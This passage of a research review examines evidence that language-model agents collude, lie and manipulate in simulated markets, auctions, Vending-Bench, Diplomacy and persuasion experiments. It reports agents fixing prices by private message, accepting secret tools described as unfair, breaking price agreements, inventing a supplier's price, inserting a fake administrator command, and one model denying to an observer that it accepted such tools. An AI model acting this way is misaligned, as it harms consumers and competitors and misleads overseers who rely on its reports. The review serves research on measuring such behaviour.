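Fish and colleagues argue that the agents kept prices high partly because they feared a price war. To test this, they reset each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain why the effects went in opposite directions.

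This is good evidence that the agents act on their written plans. It's weaker evidence that fear of a price war was their usual reason for charging so much, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned one.

The agents also tended to lower their prices after a competitor did, which Fish and colleagues interpret as consistent with punishment. But the response was small. With the profit-focused prompt, a competitor's price cut of 0.10 predicted a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and about half of any change carried over to the period after that.

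If Firm 1 cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there, then on these estimates Firm 2 would eventually lower its own price by only 0.05, and Firm 1 would still earn about 39 per period instead of 34. Retaliation this weak shouldn't deter a firm from undercutting. The agents might respond more strongly to a large cut than the averages suggest. But in another experiment, an agent with the profit-focused prompt charged more and earned less than a competitor with the other prompt, which also suggests that undercutting paid.

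The high prices may come partly from agents overlooking a profitable price cut. Two sellers that both miss this opportunity look the same, from prices alone, as two that deter each other from cutting prices.

### Price-fixing by private message

When agents discuss raising prices, there is less doubt that they intend to. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, using 13 models from 2025. In each of eight rounds, buyers submitted sealed bids, sellers submitted sealed asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint. The prompt told the agents to maximise their total profit. They could send private messages, but the prompt did not suggest what to send.

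Agents based on each of the models used the messages to coordinate prices in some games. A Grok 4 seller proposed, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". A Claude Opus 4 seller whose cost was 6 urged the others to hold out for at least 70. These agents noticed on their own that the messages could help them fix prices, whereas in many of the experiments in earlier sections the model did not have to take that step itself.

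The post gives little evidence about how much prices rose, because it doesn't compare the auctions with others that had no messaging. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller told the others that they had pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83, but this is the agent's own account.

The experimenters asked o3 to rate how illegal the conduct in each game looked, out of 10. It gave a score of at least 7 to 75% of Grok 4's games, 51% of its own, 36% of Claude Opus 4's and 19% of Grok 3 Beta's. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models because the post doesn't report how many games each model played or whether people checked the scores.

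The judge also rated quite different behaviour as equally bad. When the experimenters blocked messages between sellers, a DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked for 14, so that they would trade at 32. This bypasses the auction and may shut out other traders, but 32 could be an ordinary price. The judge gave this deal 10 out of 10, the same score as some attempts by sellers to fix prices.

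### Accepting an advantage described as unfair

The agents in those auctions had a private channel from the start. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would choose to have one. It used two games instead of a market: Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, and Cleanup, in which players compete for apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. An agent could accept or refuse a secret tool, which was either a channel to one other player or strategic hints shared with that player. The offer described the tool as unfair to everyone else.

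Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when a neutral description didn't mention that the tools were unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time.

Zeng and Rudzicz then tested four newer models in Liar's Bar, with 50 offers for each figure below.

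| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The wording of the offer matters a lot, so a model that refuses an advantage under one description might accept it under another. The goal in the prompt also matters, at least for some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%.

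These results show whether models choose to collude, but give little evidence about whether they would think of it themselves. They also don't show whether a model that accepts a tool can use it well. In separate games with four small open models, agents with a secret channel mostly stopped challenging their partners' bluffs, and their average score in Liar's Bar rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. So even small models can benefit from a secret channel, although nobody tested this with the newer models.

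Some models later denied having accepted a tool. When the prompt stated that an observer would see only the model's report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the secret tools, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 usually denied accepting fair tools as well, so it wasn't just hiding collusion. An investigator should rely on the system's records rather than the agent's answers.

### A year of running vending machines

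In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. This is closer to ordinary business than a bluffing game is, and nobody assigns the models a deceptive role, but there can still be pressure to win. *Andon Labs*, a page about the company, quotes a prompt from one version of the Arena that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

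GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena in July 2026. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Sol promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

If Sol planned the cut when it made the proposal, this is a clear case of manipulation. The quick reversal suggests it did, but Sol could also have made the proposal sincerely and then noticed how much it could gain by breaking the agreement. Reading its private reasoning from before it sent the email would help settle this.

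According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi and didn't tell Kimi for a week, during which both of Kimi's competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered the others bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. The offer was hard bargaining with an anticompetitive condition, but it didn't require deceiving the buyer.

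Later models didn't always behave worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels (groups of sellers that agree on prices) in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. A count of cartels alone wouldn't show that Opus 5.5 had noticed the opportunity to collude.

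*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from May 2026, describes a model that rejected a price agreement because it was risky and probably against the rules. A model that refuses for these reasons might agree if it thought nobody would punish it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

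Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run, its supplier charged $1.35 per soda and refused to lower the price. Opus 5.5 then told another supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement like this as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This rule excludes most honest mistakes, so the example is strong evidence of deception. It doesn't show how much money the lie saved, because the new supplier might have agreed to $1.00 anyway.

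### Whether stronger agents got better terms

One way to look for exploitation in the Arena is to compare each model's earnings there with its earnings when it runs alone. If a strong model were exploiting weaker ones, its lead over them should grow when they compete directly.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
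| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September, but its lead over Opus 5.5 was smaller in the Arena (about $2,400) than in solo runs ($5,200), so it probably won mainly by running its business better. Opus 5 broke by far the most agreements in July, yet it lost more of its solo earnings than Sol did and finished slightly behind. Lying doesn't seem necessary for high earnings, since GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo average, at $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

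Kimi K3 is the best candidate for a weak agent exploited by stronger ones. Both competitors had undercut it during a broken agreement, and it finished July with about $3,200, less than half of what either of them earned. But it wasn't among the top six on the solo leaderboard in September, so it might have come last even if everyone had kept their promises.

Agents can get different terms without differing in ability. In Fish and colleagues' mixed market, both agents ran the same GPT-4 model, and one earned more because of a few words in its prompt.

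Agents that shop for customers may be easier to exploit than competing sellers. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learned strategies that exploited shopping agents' biases, and consumers lost out. This is closer to a strong party using manipulation to get better terms, but it doesn't show that a larger language model would do this to a smaller one.

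These comparisons are all rough. The September Arena averages come from four games, and the solo averages for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have published margins of $2,094 and $1,338, both larger than the gap between them in July. Nobody knows how much a perfect player could earn, so we can't tell how many profitable manipulations the models missed. Andon Labs also chooses which emails and reasoning to publish, and striking examples are more likely to appear than dull ones. Press reports can also contain mistakes. For example, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's solo average of $11,182 as its result in the competition.

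### What would show a strategy

The best evidence would come from changing the conditions a strategy depends on. If sellers keep prices high to avoid retaliation, hiding their prices from one another should lead them to cut prices, because competitors could not easily detect a cut. Announcing which period is the last should have a similar effect, since nobody can retaliate after it. Sellers that had overlooked the benefit of undercutting would have no reason to respond to either change.

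Fish and colleagues tried a weaker version of this by telling agents to prefer profit received sooner. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. But even a seller that calculated perfectly might keep its price high under that instruction. In the example above, undercutting would gain the seller 7 once and then lose it 12 in every later period, so only a very impatient seller should do it.

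An experimenter could also replace one seller with a program that makes a single price cut, then measure how the other responds. Comparing the response with the profit formula would show whether the punishment was severe enough to deter a cut. If the agents can talk, running the same market without the message channel would show how much their agreements raise prices.

A log showing that Sol planned to charge $2.14 before it proposed the $2.15 minimum would be much stronger evidence of intent than the price cut alone. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives a decision, so logs are most useful when the experimenter can edit the logged plan and see whether the agent's action changes too, as Fish and colleagues did.

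Researchers can rerun a single decision in a simulated market many times. For the soda purchase, Andon Labs could restore the simulation to just before Opus 5.5 wrote to the new supplier, replace the invented $1.00 figure with the true $1.35, and still ask for $1.00. The difference between the supplier's offers with and without the lie would measure the lie's effect on the price.

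## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

Some of the earliest evidence that more advanced language models are better at lying came from *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), which tested them in a murder game. Innocent players locked in a house searched for a key while a killer tried to murder them. After each murder, the survivors talked and then voted on whom to banish. The study used four OpenAI models, all now outdated, to play the game. The table shows how often the group banished the killer, based on 50 or 100 games for each pairing.

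| Innocent players | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara compared every pair of killer models that faced the same innocent model. Four killers make six pairs, and with four innocent models this gave 24 comparisons. In 18 of them, the group banished the more advanced killer less often.

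### Eighteen comparisons out of 24

If being more advanced made no difference, each comparison would be like a coin toss. The chance of 18 or more successes would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{24}}\sum_{k=18}^{24}\binom{24}{k} = \frac{190{,}051}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 1.1\%.$$

This calculation, called a sign test, assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they aren't, because the 24 comparisons reuse only 16 results. If Curie had an unlucky run against GPT-4, for example, that one result would affect three comparisons. A fairer calculation treats each row as a ranking of the four killers. Four random rankings would do at least this well about 3% of the time.

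Even that overstates the evidence, because the same four killers appear in every row, so the rows are not independent. If a killer's rank did not depend on its victims, the table would in effect contain only one ranking. The rows average 4.5 of six pairs in the expected order. A random ranking of four models would put at least four pairs in that order 38% of the time, and at least five 17% of the time.

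In the table, the newer models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) did better than the GPT-3 models (Ada and Curie) in all 16 comparisons. Curie is larger than Ada but did worse in three of four comparisons, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in only one of four. The overall advantage of more advanced models therefore mostly reflects the change from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. Besides changing the size, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to hold conversations, which probably helps in a game about talking.

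O'Gara attributes the newer models' success to better deception during the discussions. Innocent players who hadn't seen the murder were less likely to vote against the more advanced killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons, while eyewitnesses' votes differed little. This is decent evidence that the discussions mattered, but the more advanced killers also usually waited longer before their first murder, which may also have helped them.

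### Three ways to compare models

An experimenter can test several sizes from one model family, rank many unrelated models by general ability, or vary how much one model reasons before it acts.

Testing models of several sizes from one family, all trained by the same recipe, comes closest to isolating the effect of size. Differences between them could still have other causes, because each model comes from a separate training run and distillation can pass a large model's skills to a small one. A trend in one family may also be absent in another. The most thorough comparison of this kind in voting used small trained networks of 26 sizes rather than language models.

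Comparing unrelated models can show whether stronger models tend to manipulate more, which helps predict how the next release might behave. It can't identify the cause, because the strongest models are usually also newer and larger and have had more training of every kind. Researchers often measure general ability by a model's rating on Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer.

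When a study varies how much one model reasons, the model's weights stay the same, so differences in size or training can't explain the result. For the same reason, the comparison provides no evidence about what a larger model would do.

### Stronger models do better at Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of *Diplomacy*, including the negotiations. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. A model's score was the number of years France survived plus the number of supply centres (territories that support armies and fleets) it held, with a bonus for an early win.

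Scores ranged from 29.4 for Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 for o3. Across the 12 models, score and Arena rating had a correlation of 0.65, so ratings account for about 42% of the variation in scores. Duffy and colleagues conclude that performance rises with size. That is probably right as a rough tendency, but the sizes of several of these models are secret and there are large exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest Arena rating of the 12, yet it scored 38.1, ahead of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which scored 35.4. The best evidence about size is that this Qwen3 model outscored a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 31.6.

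A high score doesn't show that a model manipulated anyone. When Duffy and colleagues ran the game without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily have been due to chance. So o3's strength doesn't seem to depend on what it says to other players.

Broken promises are closer to manipulation. GPT-4o judged whether four of the models kept their promises over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%, and Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and broken promises. Their evidence for this is thin. They describe Gemini as the larger of the two, but their list puts both in the medium class, and Google hasn't published Gemini's size.

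Another problem with counting broken promises is that a model can break one by mistake. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's units. Support orders are hard to get right, and about half of the ones that helped a unit move failed. A weak model that makes many mistakes might therefore break as many promises as a strong model that betrays other players deliberately.

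A separate experiment tested persuasion directly. Each tested model played Turkey, and Mistral Small played the other powers, all of which regarded Turkey as an enemy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 were the best at improving these relationships, while GPT-4.1 mini had little effect unless it inserted a fake administrator command into its messages. This fits the idea that stronger models are more persuasive, but these models come from different developers.

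### Reasoning scores and lies

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested eight models, the newest from 2024, to see whether those that reason better also lie more. In each trial, a model privately chose action A or B and then sent a message to the other player, who chose last. The prompt didn't mention deception. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as a lie if it announced one action when the model had chosen the other.

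Lying can help a player in a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, but it should help less in a stag hunt, where both players do best by coordinating. The table shows the number of lies in 144 trials of each version, alongside each model's score on MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning.

| Model | MATH score | Matching pennies | Stag hunt | Matching pennies, other player had already chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
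| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 40.9% | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.4% | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.9% | 23 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 61.0% | 32 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.5% | 41 | 31 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no comparable score | 41 | 34 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.4% | 71 | 61 | 25 |

Taylor and Bergen measured how much more each model lied in matching pennies than in the stag hunt. Across the seven models with a comparable MATH score, this difference correlated with the score at 0.81 (p = 0.028). They also tested two other differences, and neither correlated significantly with the score. With three tests, the usual threshold for each is a p-value below about 0.017, which this result does not meet. Without Claude Opus, the correlation falls to about 0.62 and is no longer significant.

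Taylor and Bergen say in their abstract that models with better reasoning tend to deceive at higher rates, but later in the paper they describe the evidence as weak. The number of lies in matching pennies had a correlation of about 0.54 with the MATH score, and with only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet had almost identical MATH scores, yet Haiku lied twice and Sonnet 41 times. The larger Claude Opus lied less often than Sonnet.

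The evidence that the models responded to incentives is better. Five of them lied significantly less when the other player had already chosen and a lie couldn't help. The other three had told at most seven lies in the first place, so their counts could not fall much.

### An AI judge and one strong exception

The largest recent comparison of unrelated models concerns advice instead of games. In June 2026, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, a person close to retirement must choose between safe savings and riskier investments. GPT-4o played the user in each four-turn conversation. It also scored the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, such as flattery, false urgency and fabrication. For scoring, GPT-4o had access to the model's private reasoning as well as its replies.

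Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 had average total manipulation scores above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine models. All four had Arena ratings above 1420. The only other model rated above 1420 was GPT-5.4, which had the second-highest rating but a low manipulation score.

The four high scorers were all among the five highest-rated of the 12 models with ratings, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The pattern probably isn't luck, but it could have several causes. The five highest-rated models are mostly recent flagships, while the rest include old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote most of the scenarios, which may have affected its score.

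Generally capable models don't always score high on the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 is one that didn't. Yue and colleagues suggest that its safety training may explain this. In a further experiment that supports their explanation, they instructed GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 to pursue goals such as steering the user towards one option or making the user more dependent. Simulated users became less independent when talking to DeepSeek but hardly changed when talking to GPT-5.4. But the benchmark measures what models tend to do, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would be bad at manipulation if it tried.

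The total score is also a doubtful measure of influence. Simulated users tended to stay *more* independent when scores for "strategic sandbagging", one of the three most common strategies, were higher. A model could therefore get a high total partly from behaviour that doesn't influence users.

Yue and colleagues write that their results corroborate observations by Google DeepMind, citing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). That paper doesn't support the claim, because it reports no measurements of manipulation. It proposes a way to test AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory and social cognition, and illustrates the method with scores for hypothetical systems. It leaves to other work a full account of how systems tend to behave.

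### Four sizes of Qwen3

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) compared model sizes within a family. It tested 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, including four from the Qwen3 family.

In one of the games, two players each request a whole number of points from 11 to 20. Both get what they request, and a player whose request is exactly one below the other's gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People most often ask for 17. Bin Tareaf measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each model's requests were from the human ones.

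| Model | Distance from human requests | Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Final contribution to a shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.637 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.576 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.218 | 85% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.062 | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.166 | 100% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.224 | 100% | 79% |

According to Bin Tareaf, the first column shows that strategic depth improves steadily with size in Qwen3. No other family shows this pattern, and in Qwen2.5 the larger model was slightly further from people.

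"Strategic depth" is a misleading name for this measure. A distance of 0.637 means that the 4B model's requests were on average almost six points away from human ones. Since people cluster around 17 and nobody can ask for more than 20, the model must usually have asked for something close to 11. This is better described as bad play than as shallow reasoning, because the best reply to a request of 11 is 20. The 32B model's similarity to people also doesn't show that it would beat them, since a player who expects an opponent to ask for 17 should ask for 16.

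Contributions to a shared pool are arguably more relevant to self-interest. A player gets back only 0.4 points for each point they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Larger Qwen3 models contributed less than smaller ones, but larger Qwen2.5 models contributed more. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma shows no steady trend.

Even if size had no effect, scores for four model sizes would rise or fall steadily with size one time in twelve by chance. When only one of several columns shows such a trend, it is weak evidence that size is the cause, even if the differences between these particular models are real. The prompt can affect results as much as size does. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. These games also don't directly test manipulation, so this comparison, the cleanest of language model sizes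 in games, is only indirectly relevant.

### More reasoning with the same weights

Bin Tareaf also asked the models to reason step by step before acting. This reduced Qwen3 8B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points, a change as large as any difference between sizes. The model didn't benefit, because both players were copies of it and each earns less when both defect than when both cooperate.

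In a 2024 study cited by Taylor and Bergen, Hagendorff found that asking models to reason step by step made some of them more deceptive. But extended thinking did not consistently help models in Georgousis and colleagues' repeated games, and written reasoning made Llama 3.3 70B worse at playing the Fascist role in *Secret Hitler*. Reasoning may make some models more willing to deceive without making them better at it.

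Most of these experiments only switch reasoning on or off, often by changing the prompt. Testing one model at several token limits with the same instructions would show more clearly whether longer reasoning helps.

Training a model to reason is a different kind of change because it alters the weights. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, players could accept an offered share of 100 points or reject it and receive 40. R1-Distill, the only model trained specifically to reason, was also the only one of the 12 that accepted offers of 40 or more and nearly always rejected lower ones. This suggests that reasoning training may help, but the evidence comes from one model that completed only part of the experiment.

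### Persuading people

Researchers have varied model size most carefully in experiments on persuading people. Persuasion isn't always manipulation, since a true and relevant argument can change someone's mind. But these experiments measure actual changes in opinion, which an AI judge can't measure. Gausen (2025) points out in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute, that an automated test can detect persuasive arguments, but how well they work depends on the listener and what they already believe.

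Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write short messages about ten American political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 participants. They gave the open models the same further training after pretraining, so that differences at this stage wouldn't distort the comparison. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameter count added about 2.9 points (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm).

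Much of this gain arose because some small models failed at the basic task, writing incoherently, wandering off topic or arguing for the wrong side. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these failures, the effect of size was no longer significant. The largest models already completed the task perfectly, and Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo weren't significantly more persuasive than a model with seven billion parameters.

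Greater size may still have helped by making the models coherent, but the adjustment suggests that making an already coherent model larger would help less.

A second experiment used conversations instead of messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and estimated how much persuasion increased with each tenfold increase in training compute.

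| Models compared | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models given the same later training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own later training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The gain of 1.83 points reported earlier is the best available estimate of the effect of scale. The same experiment also estimated the effect for models that developers had trained in their own ways, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be a gain of the same size or a small loss. Rankings of unrelated models usually have this weakness.

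Later training can matter more than scale. In a direct comparison, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe both had the same scale. By their main estimate, a hundredfold increase in compute would add only about 3.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

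Training aimed at persuasion had a similar effect on a small model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies from Llama 3.1 8B at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The result shows that a small model can produce persuasive replies, but not that it can recognise them without a larger model's help.

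In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, published an overview titled *How do AI models persuade?* The overview also ranks later training above scale as an influence on persuasiveness. It reports that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, since a model that makes more factual claims in a conversation may run out of accurate ones.

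### Floors and ceilings

A test that is too hard or too easy can hide a real difference between models. The earlier formula for test performance, $P = \sigma(\theta - b)$ with $a = 1$, shows how. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model have abilities $\theta$ of 0, 2 and 4 and face tasks of three difficulties $b$.

| Task | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($b=-4$) | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
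| Moderate ($b=2$) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Hard ($b=8$) | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |

The gap in ability between neighbouring models is the same on every task, but it is obvious only on the moderate one. The 100% maximum score hides differences on the easy task (a ceiling effect), and all three models fail almost every time on the hard task (a floor effect).

Ceiling and floor effects both appear in the experiments described so far. In Pham's safety-evaluation game, all four models chose deception in every trial, so that choice couldn't have shown a difference between them. Hackenburg and colleagues' smallest models couldn't write a coherent message. Results improve steeply with size as models become able to do so, but that improvement is little evidence of whether a large model would improve if it were made larger.

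An experimenter can avoid this by testing every model at several difficulties. An election test, for example, could vary the number of candidates or the number of ballots that help the voter. A chance rate is also a kind of floor, as the random voter's results in Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' benchmark show.

### The target's size matters too

When one model tries to fool another, the result depends on both. A larger model may be a better manipulator, but it may also be harder to manipulate. The invented figures below give success rates for manipulators of three sizes against targets of three sizes.

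| | Small target | Medium target | Large target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small manipulator | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Medium manipulator | 55% | 40% | 25% |
| Large manipulator | 70% | 55% | 40% |

Each step up in the manipulator's size raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, and each step up in the target's size lowers it by 15. A large manipulator facing a small target succeeds seven times as often as a small one facing a large target. But when every player runs on the same model, the two effects cancel and the success rate is always 40%, so an experimenter who tested only those pairings could easily conclude that size doesn't matter.

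The *Hoodwinked* results show a similar pattern. Averaged over all four innocent models, the group banished the two GPT-3 killers in 57% of games and the two newer killers in 30%, a gap of 27 points. But the newer models were also much better at catching killers. In games where one model played every role, the averages were 44% for the GPT-3 models and 35% for the newer ones, a gap of only about 10 points. Several of the *Among Us* experiments also gave every player in a match the same model, so their results are a poor guide to how a strong model would play against a weak one.

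Testing every model against the same target makes the results easier to compare. Hackenburg and colleagues drew their participants from the same population for every model, and Duffy and colleagues used the same opponents in every *Diplomacy* game. But the results cover only that target. A large model's advantage over a 24-billion-parameter opponent might shrink or vanish against a stronger one.

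The target can also change how the manipulator behaves. Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which Kimi K2 threatened an Italy played by Devstral Small, got the concessions it demanded, and invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi K2 faced o3 and gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. These games fit the suggestion from *So Long Sucker* that a model may exploit weaker opponents and cooperate with its equals, but they don't establish a pattern, because they were hand-picked and Kimi K2 played a different country in each.

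To separate these effects, an experimenter should pair every size of manipulator with every size of target, ideally using models from one family. Four sizes make 16 pairings, so playing each pairing 50 times would take 800 games, which is feasible with open models. The experimenter would still need to repeat this with more than one kind of game, because success at one kind of manipulation may not predict success at another well.

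Elections and matching markets are simpler to study because the mechanism doesn't become harder to manipulate as models get larger. An experimenter only has to vary the size of the model that votes and check its ballots against the oracle. This could already be done with Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' benchmark, using the four Qwen3 models.

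## Telling manipulation apart from general strategic skill

Win rates and counts of lies alone cannot distinguish manipulation from general strategic skill. A model can win a game by playing well without manipulating its opponents, and it may avoid lying only because it cannot work out which lie would help. This is a problem for most comparisons between models.

### How CICERO won

When Meta released CICERO in 2022, the press credited it with skill at negotiation and trickery. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 24 games between copies of CICERO and people recruited from *Diplomacy* forums, and CICERO won 20 of them.

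To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and they read CICERO's plans from its internal records. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and had not already planned it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while CICERO succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts.

CICERO also seemed to break fewer commitments than people did. The researchers' software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. These figures are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were real. But players marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's.

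In a separate experiment, seven copies of CICERO played one another in 180 games of Diplomacy. Only three copies in each game could send messages. Depending on the game, these were CICERO's normal messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind of message gained a player about 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

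So CICERO probably won mostly through tactics. But the experiment with copies may understate how much talking helps against people, because CICERO accepted only 7.0% of other copies' attempts to persuade it.

CICERO was also unusually easy to study in this way. It combined a small language model with a separate planning program, so the researchers could change its messages without changing its tactics. In most newer agents, one model both plans and writes the messages.

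### Cooperation by mistake

A model that plays badly can look safer than it is. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that when an agent cooperates because it lacks strategic skill, people could mistake this for evidence of safe behaviour. The agent might stop cooperating once it could pursue its goals competently.

GPT-4o may be an example. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. The paper also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. These newer models almost always defected when they played a game only once. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

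GPT-4o's reasoning suggests that goodwill doesn't fully explain this. In some cases it recognised that one action was best whatever the other players did, but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Choosing at random makes sense in rock-paper-scissors, but is pointless when one action is always best.

Tilli has other doubts about testing language models on classic dilemmas. The games are very simple, small changes in wording can change the results, and the models' training data probably included discussions of the games. She proposes testing individual properties of agents instead. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has a property, and separately work out how that property affects what happens when agents interact.

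Her list of properties covers motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication, social norms and strategic intelligence. It separates deception, persuasiveness and keeping commitments from the ability to identify equilibria, and it separates the capability to deceive from the propensity to do so. A researcher can test one property with many different tasks, so a quirk in the wording of one task matters less. Researchers could then use full simulations to check predictions. For example, an agent that can compute a profitable lie and tends to tell such lies should also tell them in a simulated market.

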